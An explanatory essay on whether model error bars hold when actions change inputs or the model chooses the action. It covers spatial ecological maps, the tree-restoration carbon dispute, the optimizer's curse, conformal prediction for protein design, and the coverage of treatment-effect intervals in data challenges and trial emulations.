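Meyer and Pebesma set the threshold at the 95th percentile because, in 972 simulations on maps of Europe, the error inside the area then matched the cross-validation error almost exactly on average. In one simulation with 50 training sites and an outcome between 0 and 1, the typical error was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. The index correlated with the size of the error at 0.71. The model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and disagreement among its trees did not follow the pattern of errors.

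The area and the error estimate have to come from the same cross-validation folds. When training points lay in 50 tight clusters, random folds gave an estimated error of 0.021 and a small area around the clusters, while holding out whole clusters gave an estimated error of 0.039 and a much larger area. The true errors inside these areas were 0.024 and 0.043, so each estimate was roughly right for its own area. Using the smaller estimate for the larger area would understate the error.

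Meyer and Pebesma call the method a first attempt. The index ignores how many training sites are near a new site, so it is the same whether the new site is close to one isolated training site or to dozens. Their software now also counts the training sites within the threshold distance, according to *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024).

The importance weights could also make the index miss some interventions. Meyer and Pebesma measure a predictor's importance by how much the squared error rises when its values are shuffled. For a linear effect, that rise is proportional to the square of the predictor's standard deviation. A gene that hardly varied in untouched cells therefore gets almost no weight, and dividing its values by their standard deviation only partly compensates. If someone activates that gene, the index may barely change.

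### Familiar inputs do not guarantee a familiar relation

In all 972 simulations, the outcome was a fixed function of the climate variables. Novel inputs could mislead the model, but the relation between inputs and outcome never changed. Real actions can change either one:

| | Relation between inputs and outcome intact | Relation changed |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | No alarm, and the error bar should hold. Example: silencing an enzyme much like those already silenced | No alarm, but the error bar can fail. Example: the air-quality sensor whose winter readings stayed in the usual range while cold and ageing altered their meaning |
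| Unfamiliar inputs | An alarm, possibly a needless one. Example: a drug dose above any tested, where the response continues along the model's curve | An alarm, and the error bar can fail. Example: a forest in a hotter climate, where extra carbon dioxide also changes how trees grow |

Every detector described so far can at best tell the rows apart. Its score depends only on the inputs, so if an action doesn't change the distribution of inputs, the distribution of scores doesn't change either. A threshold that flags 5% of the old cases then also flags 5% of the new ones, even when coverage has fallen sharply, as it did for the cells with the unrecorded nutrient. The ratio that Li and colleagues recommend has the same limitation, because it also concerns only which distribution the inputs come from.

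Suppose a laboratory plans 100 actions, 70 with familiar inputs and 30 with unfamiliar ones. Assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed for 10 actions in each group, and that predictions fail only for those 20. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs flags 30 actions, 20 of them needlessly. Of the 70 it accepts, 10 predictions fail, or 14%, compared with 20% without a detector. If the model also extrapolated badly, more of the flags would be justified, but the 10 failures among familiar inputs would remain.

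Detectors can still help with interventions, because many actions produce unusual combinations of recorded inputs. If two genes always rise and fall together in untouched cells, silencing one of them creates a combination that a detector can flag by measuring distance over both genes. Treating mildly ill patients for the first time also creates a new combination, of treatment and low severity, which a detector can flag if severity is recorded. A detector is therefore most useful when the records include the usual causes of the variable being set.

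Adding an input that states whether someone set the variable is not enough to identify which actions the model would predict well. If every training case was only observed, this label makes all actions unfamiliar, including those the model would predict well. If the training data include past interventions, the label is familiar, and the detector again has to rely on the other features that describe the action. Comparing predictions with measured outcomes can reveal a changed relation directly, but only after someone has acted.

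### A biomass map that worked only near its data

Ecological maps are a good test of these ideas because people use them to decide where to act. Meyer and Pebesma (2022) note in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables* that researchers also use them as inputs to other maps.

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, examined maps of forest biomass, the weight of living trees above ground. They used inventories of 11.8 million trees in central Africa to estimate biomass in squares of one kilometre, and trained a random forest on 28,225 of these squares. Its 36 inputs described climate, terrain, soil and the light that the forest reflects to a satellite. They then validated the same kind of model in two ways:

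| Validation | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| 44 geographic clusters, each held back in turn | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Guessing the average, with no inputs | – | 82 |

R² is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass. With random folds, most test squares have training squares close by, and biomass is correlated over distances up to about 120 km. Under random validation, the model's error was 31% lower than the error from guessing the average, but it was only about 5% lower when the model predicted a whole cluster.

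In another test, Ploton and colleagues removed all training squares within a chosen distance of each test square. R² fell from 0.50 with no gap to about 0.15 at 50 km and almost zero beyond 100 km. A model given only a square's coordinates did about as well as the original at every distance. The environmental inputs seem to have served mainly as a substitute for location, since another model could predict a square's position from them to within about 25 km.

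Ploton and colleagues kept only test squares whose conditions stayed within the range of the remaining training data. A detector that checks each variable's range would have flagged none of these squares, yet the model had no skill at 100 km. Nobody had intervened in these forests. The model failed on familiar inputs because the relation it had learned was local and changed elsewhere. A distance over all 36 inputs might have done better, because their combinations were distinctive enough to reveal location, but Ploton and colleagues did not test one.

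Random cross-validation gives a fair estimate of accuracy for a square surrounded by inventory plots, but it gives little information about accuracy in a distant forest, or in the same forest under a future climate. Ploton and colleagues do not claim that published biomass maps are necessarily wrong.

### The tree-restoration estimate

*The global tree restoration potential* (Bastin, Finegold and colleagues, July 2019) estimated that the world has room for an extra 0.9 billion hectares of tree canopy, which could store 205 billion tonnes of carbon. The paper called tree restoration "our most effective climate change solution to date" and received intense media coverage.

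Bastin and colleagues inspected satellite images of 78,774 half-hectare plots in protected areas, where people have had relatively little influence on vegetation. They trained a random forest to predict each plot's tree cover from ten climate, soil and terrain variables, and in cross-validation it explained about 71% of the variation. They then applied it to all land and subtracted existing trees, cropland and cities, which left the 0.9 billion hectares.

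The carbon stage used no trained model. Bastin and colleagues multiplied the additional canopy by published averages of carbon per hectare for each forest type, according to their supplementary material. The average for tropical forest was 282.5 tonnes, and the averages included carbon in the soil as well as in the trees.

Bastin and colleagues estimated uncertainty for the tree-cover stage by comparing the maps from the five models fitted during cross-validation. The models' predictions for a location had an average standard deviation of about 9 percentage points of tree cover, or 28% of the mean. They put the uncertainty in the global canopy total below 1%. Any two of these models shared three quarters of their training data, so the comparison mostly measures how sensitive the map was to leaving out some plots. They mention no geographic separation between folds in the supplement, so the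 71% may also be too optimistic for places far from any plot.

They did run a simple novelty check, comparing the range of each variable in the plots with its range across the globe. On average, the map was about 8% extrapolation. They also warned that their 2050 projections were highly uncertain because these went beyond the present range of climates.

Lang (2019) reports that *Science* had published four technical comments and three letters by October 2019. In *Comment on “The global tree restoration potential”*, Veldman, Aleman and colleagues (2019) argued that the carbon figure was about five times too large, which would put the true value near 41 billion tonnes. They objected that the calculation overstated gains in soil carbon, counted planting trees on savannas, grasslands and shrublands as restoration, and did not guard against the warming that trees can cause at high latitudes and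 elevations.

The soil objection concerns the difference between the carbon a forest holds and the carbon gained by creating it. Suppose a tropical forest holds 282.5 tonnes of carbon per hectare, including 100 in the soil, and a nearby grassland holds 85 tonnes, including 80 in the soil. Turning the grassland into forest gains 197.5 tonnes per hectare, not 282.5. The supplement doesn't describe subtracting the carbon that treeless land already holds, so the objection looks sound, whatever the exact size of the error.

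Two further comments dealt with the climate benefit. Friedlingstein, Allen and colleagues (2019) found the estimate inconsistent with how the global carbon cycle responds to emissions. Skidmore, Wang and colleagues (2019) calculated that absorbing human emissions would take at least three times as much land.

Bastin and colleagues maintained in their main reply that their "original estimations are accurate" (reported in Sterman and Kapmeier, 2020, *Can trees solve the climate crisis?*). In a separate reply to Skidmore and colleagues, Crowther and co-authors (2019) said that the critics had used a yearly rate of storage achievable by 2050, whereas the original estimate set no time limit. That is a fair defence of 205 billion tonnes as an eventual total, but it makes the figure less relevant to near-term climate policy. In Sterman and Kapmeier's simulation of planting 900 million hectares from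 2020, the trees removed about 95 billion tonnes of carbon by 2100 and lowered warming by about a tenth of a degree.

In May 2020, Bastin and colleagues published an *Erratum for the Report*, which covered both the paper and their reply and listed three points that needed clarification or correction. Sterman and Kapmeier quote the erratum as saying "This was incorrect" about the claim that restoration is the most effective solution. The corrected article calls restoration "one of the most effective carbon drawdown solutions to date" but keeps the figure of 205 billion tonnes. It also notes that only about 45% of emitted carbon dioxide stays in the air. If the same proportion applies to removal, storing 205 billion tonnes of carbon would lower the amount in the air by about 92 billion tonnes, roughly a third of the 300 billion that human activity has added.

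An input-based detector would probably have missed most of what the critics disputed. An area-of-applicability check would have been stricter than the range check, because it also flags unusual combinations of variables, and it might have excluded some regions from the tree-cover map. But many savannas have climates and soils much like those of protected plots, and the ten inputs do not include fire, which can keep land open where the climate would support forest. Disagreement among the five models was a partial warning. It was higher in the wet tropical forests of central Africa than in those of Asia and South America, which Bastin and colleagues took as a sign that African land can be stable as either dense forest or open country. No detector can settle whether planting trees on a savanna counts as restoration, because that is partly a question of values.

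No detector attached to the tree-cover model could have settled the carbon dispute, because the carbon total was calculated by multiplication after the model had made its predictions. The error bar of less than 1% applied to global canopy, while the critics disputed the carbon total by a factor of five. Testing the multiplication step would require measuring carbon, including soil carbon, on the same land before and after trees grow there.

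## What happens to error bars when the model also chooses the action?

In the tree-restoration study, people proposed the action and a model predicted part of the result. In protein engineering, the model often chooses the action as well. It scores thousands of candidate proteins, and the laboratory makes the ones with the highest predictions. Error bars that contain the true value for 90% of all candidates can then miss it for most of the proteins the laboratory makes.

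### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a model scores 100 candidate proteins whose true values follow a standard normal distribution. Each prediction equals the true value plus an independent standard normal error, so an interval of ±1.645 around the prediction contains the true value for 90% of candidates.

The true values and the errors each have variance 1, so the predictions have variance 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the top prediction averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Because true values and errors contribute equally to the variance of the predictions, on average half of that 3.55 comes from the true value and half from error.

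Among candidates with prediction v, the true value is normal with mean v/2 and variance ½. This also holds for the chosen candidate, because the laboratory picked it using only the predictions. If the top prediction is 3.55, its interval runs from 1.90 to 5.19, while the true value has a mean of 1.77 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The true value lies above 1.90 only about 43% of the time. Averaging over all possible values of the top prediction gives 44%.

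| Candidates scored | Average top prediction | Average true value of that candidate | Coverage of its 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 75% |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 19% |

Scoring more candidates is still worthwhile, since the winner's true value keeps rising, but its error bar becomes less and less reliable.

Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), in the context of business decisions. With three options of equal true value and standard normal errors, the chosen option's true value falls 0.85 below its estimate on average. This shortfall is smaller when the true values are further apart, because the choice then depends more on true value and less on error. However, the shortfall shrinks more slowly than they first reported. Their 2007 correction raised the average for true values 1 apart from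 0.22 to 0.54.

### What a Bayesian correction has to get right

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to put a prior on the true values, model the errors, and choose by the posterior mean. In the example, a prediction of v has a posterior mean of v/2 and a 90% interval of v/2 ± 1.16, so the interval for a top prediction of 3.55 is 0.61 to 2.94. The interval has 90% coverage however many candidates the model scored, because the posterior already accounts for everything the choice depended on.

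This correction can also change which candidate ranks first. For example, if protein A has a prediction of 3 with an error variance of 1, and protein B has a prediction of 4 with an error variance of 3, then A's posterior mean is 1.5 and B's is 1.

Both the prior and the error model have to be right. If the analyst assumes that the true values have a standard deviation of 2 when it is actually 1, the posterior mean becomes 0.8v, or 2.84 for the typical winner, and coverage for the winner falls to about 71%. Coverage across all 100 candidates is still 93%, so a routine calibration check would not reveal the problem. If the prior is right but the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of the assumed 1, coverage for the winner is about 63%. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) likewise warns that Bayesian analysis is arguably especially sensitive to the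 prior when the results have been selected.

A well-regularized model already pulls its predictions towards the average, so on familiar proteins the bias may be smaller than in this example. But the highest predictions often lie far from the training data. According to the review *Advancing genetic engineering with active learning*, flawed designs often arise when a model extrapolates to extraordinarily high fitness. (*Fitness* here means any measured property that the engineer wants to increase, such as brightness.)

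### When the training data influence the test

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this situation *feedback covariate shift*. A laboratory measures some proteins, a model trained on those measurements determines which new proteins are likely to be designed, and the laboratory then makes one of them. As in ordinary covariate shift, the relation between sequence and fitness stays the same, but here the distribution of new inputs depends on the training data. If a measurement error makes one protein's fitness look too high, the model overestimates the fitness of similar sequences and the laboratory is more likely to make them.

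The assumption that the relation stays fixed is more plausible here than in the earlier medical and ecological examples. The experimenter sets the protein's sequence in both the training data and the test, so no hidden cause of the sequence can distort the comparison. The assumption could still fail if the assay changes between rounds, or if the protein has to work in a patient instead of a dish.

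In Fannjiang and colleagues' experiments, the probability of designing sequence x is proportional to exp(λ × predicted fitness of x). At λ = 0, every sequence is equally likely. At λ = 6, a sequence with a predicted fitness of 1.5 is about 20 times as likely as one with a predicted fitness of 1.0.

Their method extends weighted conformal prediction, which reweights past errors to match the new inputs. Each protein's weight is the probability of designing it divided by its probability of appearing in the training data. To decide whether a fitness value y belongs in the 90% interval for a new design, the analyst proceeds as follows:

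1. Add the design to the data as if its measured fitness were y.
2. Remove one of the originally measured proteins, retrain the model on the rest, and record the new model's error on the removed protein. Use the same model to calculate how likely the procedure would have been to design that protein, and hence its weight.
3. Repeat this for every measured protein, and then for the design itself, whose removal restores the original data.
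4. Keep y unless the proteins with smaller errors than the design carry at least 90% of the total weight.

The calculation swaps each measured protein in turn with the design, treating the measured protein as the design and the design as part of the training set. The weights therefore account for how each measurement could have influenced the choice of design. The laboratory can compute them without fitting a classifier if it knows how it generated the training library and how it samples designs.

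As before, a 90% interval becomes uninformative when the new design has more than 10% of the total weight. Measured proteins have an average weight of about 1, so the design's weight can reach roughly 11 with 96 measured proteins and 43 with 384 before this happens.

This makes the method almost useless for a laboratory that always synthesizes the highest-scoring sequence. In a library of 8,192 equally likely sequences, the chosen sequence has a weight of 8,192, and a measured sequence has a weight of zero unless the retrained model would have ranked it first. The method therefore needs a design procedure with some randomness.

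### Two tests on designed proteins

Fannjiang and colleagues first used a set of 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, covering every combination of two parent proteins' amino acids at 13 positions. Because every variant had been measured for red and blue brightness, they could check any design without new experiments. They trained a linear model, which included interactions between positions, on 96, 192 or 384 variants and repeated each simulated campaign 2,000 times.

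For blue brightness, the 90% intervals met their coverage target, and their coverage never exceeded 92.4%. But many intervals contained the entire range of fitness in the data with 96 training proteins and λ = 4 or 6, or with 192 and λ = 6. Ordinary covariate-shift weights, which do not account for the feedback and have no guarantee here, often gave even wider intervals.

The intervals were still useful for deciding how ambitious the designs should be. For red brightness, the average predicted fitness kept rising with λ, so an engineer using the predictions alone would have had reason to keep increasing λ. Above λ = 2, however, the intervals became less likely to lie entirely above the brightness of one of the parents.

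The second test measured how well variants of the protein shell of adeno-associated virus (AAV), which gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells, packaged their genetic cargo. With about 8.55 million measured sequences, Fannjiang and colleagues could train a neural network on most of them and calibrate on 10,000 others. Because the network was not trained on the calibration data, ordinary weighted conformal prediction was valid. Coverage stayed very close to 90% at every setting from λ = 1 to 7. The share of infinite intervals was near zero up to λ = 4 but exceeded 17% at λ = 7. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) reuses this experiment and finds that similar weights can also calibrate whole predictive distributions.

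### Many rounds of design

Laboratories usually run several rounds, and each new measurement changes the model that chooses the next protein. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) shows that conformal prediction can in principle still give valid error bars in this setting. Its theorem covers any joint distribution of the data that has a probability density, so validity doesn't require exchangeability, which only makes the calculation manageable.

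The theorem involves every order in which the same measurements could have arrived. Each measurement's weight is the total probability of the orders in which it comes last, divided by the total probability of all orders. With 32 initial proteins and one design, there are 33! orders, or about 9 × 10³⁶, and the analyst also needs to know how probable each one is.

For repeated protein design, both problems become easier. The relation between sequence and fitness is the same in every order, so it cancels out, and the laboratory knows its own design probabilities. The order of the initial random sample doesn't matter. The calculation still involves about 52 million arrangements by the fifth round, so Prinster and colleagues consider only the most recent rounds. Using the last two reduces the number to 1,332. Ignoring the earlier rounds makes the weights approximate, so the exact guarantee no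 longer applies.

They tested the approximation on the same fluorescent proteins, adding one protein per round. With a linear model, 32 initial proteins and λ = 8, weights based on the last two rounds kept the intervals at their target coverage through all five rounds. With Fannjiang and colleagues' one-round weights, coverage fell below the target in rounds two to four. With a small neural network, weights based on the last three or four rounds kept the target coverage for ten rounds, although some intervals were infinitely wide.

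Prinster and colleagues also tested a setting in which a Gaussian process favoured measurements where its predictions were most uncertain. Their intervals kept coverage over 70 steps, while the competing methods, including Gibbs and Candès's rule for widening intervals after a miss, fell short. In further experiments, they avoided infinite intervals by limiting how strongly the model could favour particular designs, so a laboratory can have informative intervals if it accepts more cautious designs.

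The weights are harder to obtain when the laboratory doesn't know its sampling probabilities. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the difficulty of evaluating such ratios has limited the practical use of conformal methods, particularly in very large spaces such as biological sequences. The paper's method assumes that the user starts with a safe way of choosing actions.

### Calibration in protein engineering

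Most protein engineers use the model's own uncertainty instead. Greenman, Amini and Yang (2025), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering*, tested how well this works on three data sets:

| Data set | Measured outcome | Sequences | Ways of splitting the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB1, part of an antibody-binding protein | Binding | 8,733 | Random; three splits that train on variants with few mutations and test on the rest |
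| AAV shell protein | Viability of the variant | 284,009 | Random; few mutations to many; random mutants to designed sequences |
| Meltome, proteins from 13 species | Stability under heat | 27,951 | Random |

The seven methods compared were Bayesian linear regression, a Gaussian process, and five versions of a convolutional neural network: a five-member ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, a variational last layer, an evidential network, and a network that predicts its own variance.

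No method was consistently best. Accuracy generally fell as the test proteins became less like the training proteins, but calibration didn't follow a clear pattern. Some models were well calibrated on the hardest splits, while others were poorly calibrated even on random splits. The ensemble was often among the most accurate neural methods and also among the worst calibrated. Linear regression and the Gaussian process were often better calibrated than the neural networks.

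Few of the 95% intervals were both narrow and high in coverage. The variational network's intervals were often narrow and covered too few outcomes, while the evidential network and linear regression tended to achieve high coverage through wide intervals. On GB1, intervals typically widened as the shift increased. On AAV, most models gave intervals of similar width on every split, so width was little indication that the test sequences were less familiar.

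The ensemble is probably poorly calibrated in part because Greenman and colleagues defined its uncertainty as only the disagreement between its members, which leaves out measurement noise. The uncertainties for dropout and the variational network also leave it out. Greenman and colleagues didn't rescale any method's intervals after training, so the results may understate how well these methods can perform on familiar proteins.

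Rescaling, however, would not fix the ranking. On the hardest splits, most methods' uncertainty had a rank correlation near zero with the size of the error. An engineer who discarded the least certain predictions there would have done little better than discarding some at random. Deep ensembles ranked errors much better in the engineering benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, so success with hulls and buildings may not carry over to proteins.

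### Does uncertainty help to choose better proteins?

Greenman and colleagues also simulated the search for the best proteins. Each search began with a random 10% of the training data and added more in several rounds. A *greedy* search picks the proteins with the highest predictions. The *upper confidence bound* rule ranks proteins by the prediction plus its uncertainty. *Thompson sampling* adds a random number to each prediction, drawn from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the estimated uncertainty.

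These two rules favour uncertain candidates, whereas Smith and Winkler's correction penalizes them, because their aims differ. In an early round, even a disappointing result improves the model, so an uncertain candidate can be worth testing. When the laboratory must commit to one protein, the aim is to choose the one with the highest expected true value.

In the searches that Greenman and colleagues highlight, the uncertainty-based rules almost always found more of the 100 best proteins than random choice, but they never beat the greedy search. With evidential uncertainty on the AAV data, the upper confidence bound did worse than random choice. Greenman and colleagues suggest that either the uncertainty estimates were too poor to help or these search problems were simple enough to solve without exploration.

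Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Deciphering key factors of active learning performance in biomolecular design*, provide evidence that the best search method depends on the starting data. They simulated searches on 14 protein and DNA data sets, repeating each one 70 times. With random starting data, the greedy search was most often the best on many of the data sets. When the starting data came only from the worst 20% of sequences, it lost its advantage on several of them. With these poor starting data, Thompson sampling was almost always the best of the three on one fluorescent protein.

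Greedy search also struggled when good sequences were rare or had little in common. Uncertainty estimates therefore seem most useful when a laboratory doesn't yet have a good protein to improve on. The random starting samples in Greenman and colleagues' test would often have included one.

Zhi and colleagues found that ensembles were the best calibrated of three methods on average, which seems to conflict with the findings of Greenman and colleagues. But Zhi and colleagues checked calibration only on random splits and compared ensembles with a different set of methods than Greenman and colleagues did. Their result provides little evidence about calibration for the proteins that a search would select.

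### What closed-loop laboratories have measured

Yang, Lal and colleagues (2025), in *Active learning-assisted directed evolution*, ran such a search with real experiments. They varied five positions in an enzyme to make it produce one form of a molecule in a reaction it does not perform in nature. After measuring 216 random variants, they trained an ensemble of five neural networks and used Thompson sampling to choose 90 more, then repeated the process once. Nearly a third of the first 90 beat the best random variant. By the end, the yield of the desired product had risen from 12% to 93%.

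This shows that the predictions were useful for finding good enzymes, but not that the error bars were right. Yang and colleagues assessed calibration in simulated campaigns on two other proteins, using all the measured variants rather than only those the search selected. The ensembles were the best calibrated, but with sequence descriptions from a protein language model, the worst-calibrated method found the best proteins. A search can succeed as long as some good candidates rank near the top, even if the stated uncertainties are far off.

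Few closed-loop studies from 2025 and 2026 appear to have compared the uncertainty stated for the chosen designs with the measured outcomes. *Active learning-guided mechanistic modeling reveals context-specific regulators of CXCL9 expression*, a study of pancreatic cancer cells, uses the models' average prediction and the width of their 95% interval to choose experiments. *Active Learning-Guided Optimization of Moisture Swing Adsorption for Direct Air Capture* tracks accuracy on a test set as the laboratory adds data on materials that absorb carbon dioxide. R² rose from 0.575 in the fourth round to 0.614 in the fifth, but it can rise even when the intervals are much too narrow.

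The missing comparison would take little extra work, because the laboratory measures the chosen designs anyway. It would only have to save each prediction interval before the experiment and count how many outcomes fall inside their intervals. In a round of 90 designs, intervals with 90% coverage should contain about 81 outcomes, whereas intervals with the 44% coverage in the optimizer's-curse example would contain about 40. A gap that large would be easy to detect even if similar designs had partly correlated errors.

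## How often do intervals for treatment effects contain the true effect?

Statisticians have measured, on a large scale, how often their intervals for treatment effects contain the true effect. An observational study of a drug does not reveal the true effect, because nobody knows how the treated patients would have fared without the drug. There are two ways around this problem.

In a *data challenge*, organizers take the recorded characteristics of real people, simulate who gets treated and how each person responds, and ask contestants to estimate the effect. The organizers know the true effect, so they can check whether each interval contains it. In a *trial emulation*, researchers analyze ordinary medical records as if they came from a particular randomized trial, then compare their estimate with the trial's. The patients' responses are real, but the trial's result is also uncertain.

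### 7,700 data sets with a known answer

Dorie, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference*, describe a 2016 challenge. They started with data on 4,802 pregnancies, using 58 characteristics that a researcher might choose when studying the effect of birth weight on IQ. They simulated a treatment and an outcome 100 times in each of 77 settings, which produced 7,700 data sets. Without seeing the data, contestants submitted programs to estimate the average effect among the treated, with a 95% interval. With this many data sets, chance typically moves a method's measured coverage by less than half a percentage point.

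One of the strongest entries used *Bayesian additive regression trees* (BART), which predict an outcome by adding up many small decision trees. BART draws many plausible versions of this sum from its posterior. Each version predicts every person's outcome with and without treatment, and the average difference between the two predictions is one draw of the treatment effect. The interval spans the middle 95% of these draws.

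BART's estimates were among the most accurate, but its intervals covered only about 82% of the true effects. After the challenge, the organizers and one of the teams tried several repairs:

| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals | Change in average interval length |
|---|---|---|
| BART as submitted | about 82% | – |
| BART, with each person's estimated probability of treatment as an extra input | a little over 90% | none |
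| BART, with symmetric intervals | a little over 90% | slightly longer |
| BART, with a targeted correction (TMLE) | close to 95% | about 50% longer |
| Super Learner (a weighted mix of models) with TMLE, as submitted | about 83% | – |
| The same mix with BART added | about 92% | none noticeable |

TMLE adjusts the predicted outcomes, using the estimated probability of treatment, to improve the estimate of the average effect. Nine of the 24 programs in the final comparison had coverage below 75%. Another program's intervals were on average 6.1 standard deviations of the outcome wide, about nine times the typical effect.

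### Accurate estimates with short intervals

Most of these programs estimated the effect well, with a typical error of about 0.05 standard deviations or less. Their intervals failed because they were so narrow that even a small error could leave the true effect outside them. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the estimate has a bias of one standard error, coverage falls to 83%. Coverage also falls to 83% if the estimate is unbiased but the program understates its standard error by 30%.

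The repairs suggest that BART had both problems. If its errors were normal and centred on zero, making its intervals 50% longer would raise coverage from 82% to about 96%, so short intervals alone could explain the shortfall. But adding the probability of treatment as an input raised coverage without lengthening the intervals, so the estimates must have moved closer to the truth. Dorie and colleagues also found that every method underestimated the effect on average. The simulated effects were mostly positive, and most methods shrink effects towards zero.

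Curved relations between characteristics and outcome, effects that differed between people, and poor *alignment* all made bias worse. Alignment is the degree to which the same characteristics drive both treatment and outcome. When it is poor, few of the 58 characteristics are true confounders, and a method may adjust for the wrong ones. However, the features an analyst could measure rarely explained more than 10% of the variation in the size of a method's bias across data sets, so an analyst couldn't have told from the data which estimates to distrust. This analysis concerned bias, and Dorie and colleagues said they had no strong advice on coverage.

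Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, reran the challenge with ChatGPT Codex 5.2 as the contestant. The model wrote 20 analysis scripts from the original instructions, and 17 of them ran. Nearly all had coverage that was too low. One script came close to 95%, but its intervals averaged 75 billion standard deviations in length, which is a good reason to always report width with coverage. None of the 20 scripts used BART. These results come from one model, so they are weak evidence about later ones.

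### Later challenges, and the assumption they share

The research organization Mathematica (2022) ran a further challenge, led by Mariel Finucane and Dan Thal, with simulated data that resembled evaluations of US health-care programmes meant to reduce Medicare spending. *A General Bayesian Nonparametric Approach for Estimating Population-Level and Conditional Causal Effects* (2025) reports that the data were generated in 17 ways, 16 of them with confounding, and that 58 estimators took part. The intervals were meant to contain the true effect 90% of the time. The paper also applies its own method to the same data and finds that including the estimated probability of treatment greatly improves performance, as it did for BART in 2016.

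The 2016 organizers guaranteed to contestants that the records contained every confounder. They argued that simulating hidden confounding would have meant either inventing some science for contestants to guess at or using a real theory that favoured teams who knew the subject. The coverage figures above therefore describe the easier problem, in which no hidden cause shifts the estimate, and many methods still fell short of their nominal coverage.

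The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán doubted that future challenges could drop such assumptions, but the organizers disagreed in their *Rejoinder*. For example, a challenge could include people who have no comparable untreated counterpart, and let contestants decide which effect they can still estimate.

### Copying randomized trials from insurance claims

Trial emulations face hidden confounding because doctors and patients chose the treatments. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reported the results of RCT-DUPLICATE, a programme funded by the US Food and Drug Administration that emulated 32 drug trials using three US insurance claims databases.

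For each trial, the team selected patients who met its entry criteria and had just started one of the drugs being compared. They matched patients on their probability of receiving one drug rather than the other, estimated from more than 100 recorded characteristics, and registered the analysis plan before looking at outcomes. Most results are *hazard ratios*, the rate of an event on one drug divided by the rate on the other.

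The team used three yes-or-no measures of agreement. Under *significance agreement*, both studies support the same conclusion about whether the drug works, or at least that it is not inferior. Under *estimate agreement*, the database estimate lies inside the trial's 95% interval. The third measure divides the difference between the two estimates by its standard error:

z = (trial estimate − database estimate) / √(trial variance + database variance)

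A pair agrees if z is between −1.96 and 1.96. This measure comes closest to testing coverage. If both studies estimate the same effect without bias and their standard errors are correct, 95% of pairs should agree.

| | All 32 trials | 16 copied closely | 16 copied less closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between estimates | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Significance agreement | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate agreement | 66% | 88% | 50%* |
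| Agreement on z | 75% | 88% | 69%* |
| Average z² (should be 1) | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5.8 |

*The results listed for individual trials give 44% and 63%.

The last row is calculated from the z values that Wang and Schneeweiss list for 30 trials. It excludes two less closely copied trials because their results differed too much between databases to combine. The stated errors were far too small for the less closely copied trials in the row. They were nearly right for the closely copied trials, since 16 perfectly calibrated pairs would average 1.5 or more about 7% of the time.

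The database's 95% interval contained the trial's estimate in 17 of the 30 pairs. Even perfect database intervals would have contained it in only about 22, because the trial's estimate is uncertain too.

### Why some copies failed

Some trials and their paired database studies gave different results because they estimated different effects. IMPACT, a trial of inhaled drugs for chronic lung disease, made participants stop their usual maintenance therapy at randomization, which can cause a short-term rise in bad outcomes. The claims data had no equivalent. The hazard ratio was 0.85 (interval 0.80 to 0.90) in the trial and 1.13 (interval 1.04 to 1.23) in the database. Each interval might contain the true effect it was meant to estimate, but anyone who used the database interval to predict the trial's result would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

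SAVOR-TIMI, which compared a diabetes drug with a placebo, looks more like a case of hidden confounding. Insurance claims contain no placebo users, so the team used patients who had started a much cheaper, older class of drugs, and expected the groups to differ in social and economic circumstances that claims don't capture. The trial found no effect on cardiovascular events (hazard ratio 1.00). The unadjusted database estimate was 0.65, and adjustment moved it to 0.81 (interval 0.76 to 0.86), about halfway to the trial's result on a logarithmic scale. More patients would have narrowed the interval without removing any hidden confounding.

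Copying a trial closely did not guarantee agreement either. The database study of ONTARGET, a trial of drugs for high blood pressure, counted as a close copy, but its estimate was 0.83 and the trial's was 1.01 (z = 3.46 for the difference).

To look for warning signs, the team also estimated effects on *control outcomes*, for which the right answer was already known. The results matched expectations for 83% of 35 such outcomes. But five of the six pairs with z outside the limits had passed this check. Control outcomes can reveal confounding, but they are unlikely to reveal a difference in design like the one in IMPACT.

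The team set the criteria for the 16 closely copied trials after the analyses, although those criteria concerned design rather than results. They had also chosen all 32 trials because claims data seemed able to answer their questions. Two emulations were finished before the trials' results became public, and both agreed with the trials on every measure, but one was an easy test because the trial's interval was wide, from 0.59 to 2.79. A trial's result can also differ from the true effect. Wang and Schneeweiss cite evidence that 35% of published reanalyses of trial data disagreed with the original.

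Most target trial emulations are never checked against a real trial. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, a systematic review, found 49 studies with 106 pairs of emulations and trials to compare. Of the 541 papers it excluded after a full reading, 446 had emulated hypothetical trials, which have no real results for comparison.

### Averages and individual patients

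A randomized trial measures an average effect, so an emulation can match it and still be wrong about every patient. If a drug helps half of the patients and harms the other half equally, the average effect is zero, and a model that predicts no effect for anyone would match the trial. Comparing results within subgroups would expose some of these errors, but trials have the same limitation as the conformal methods for individual effects, which is that no patient's outcome is observed both with and without the drug.

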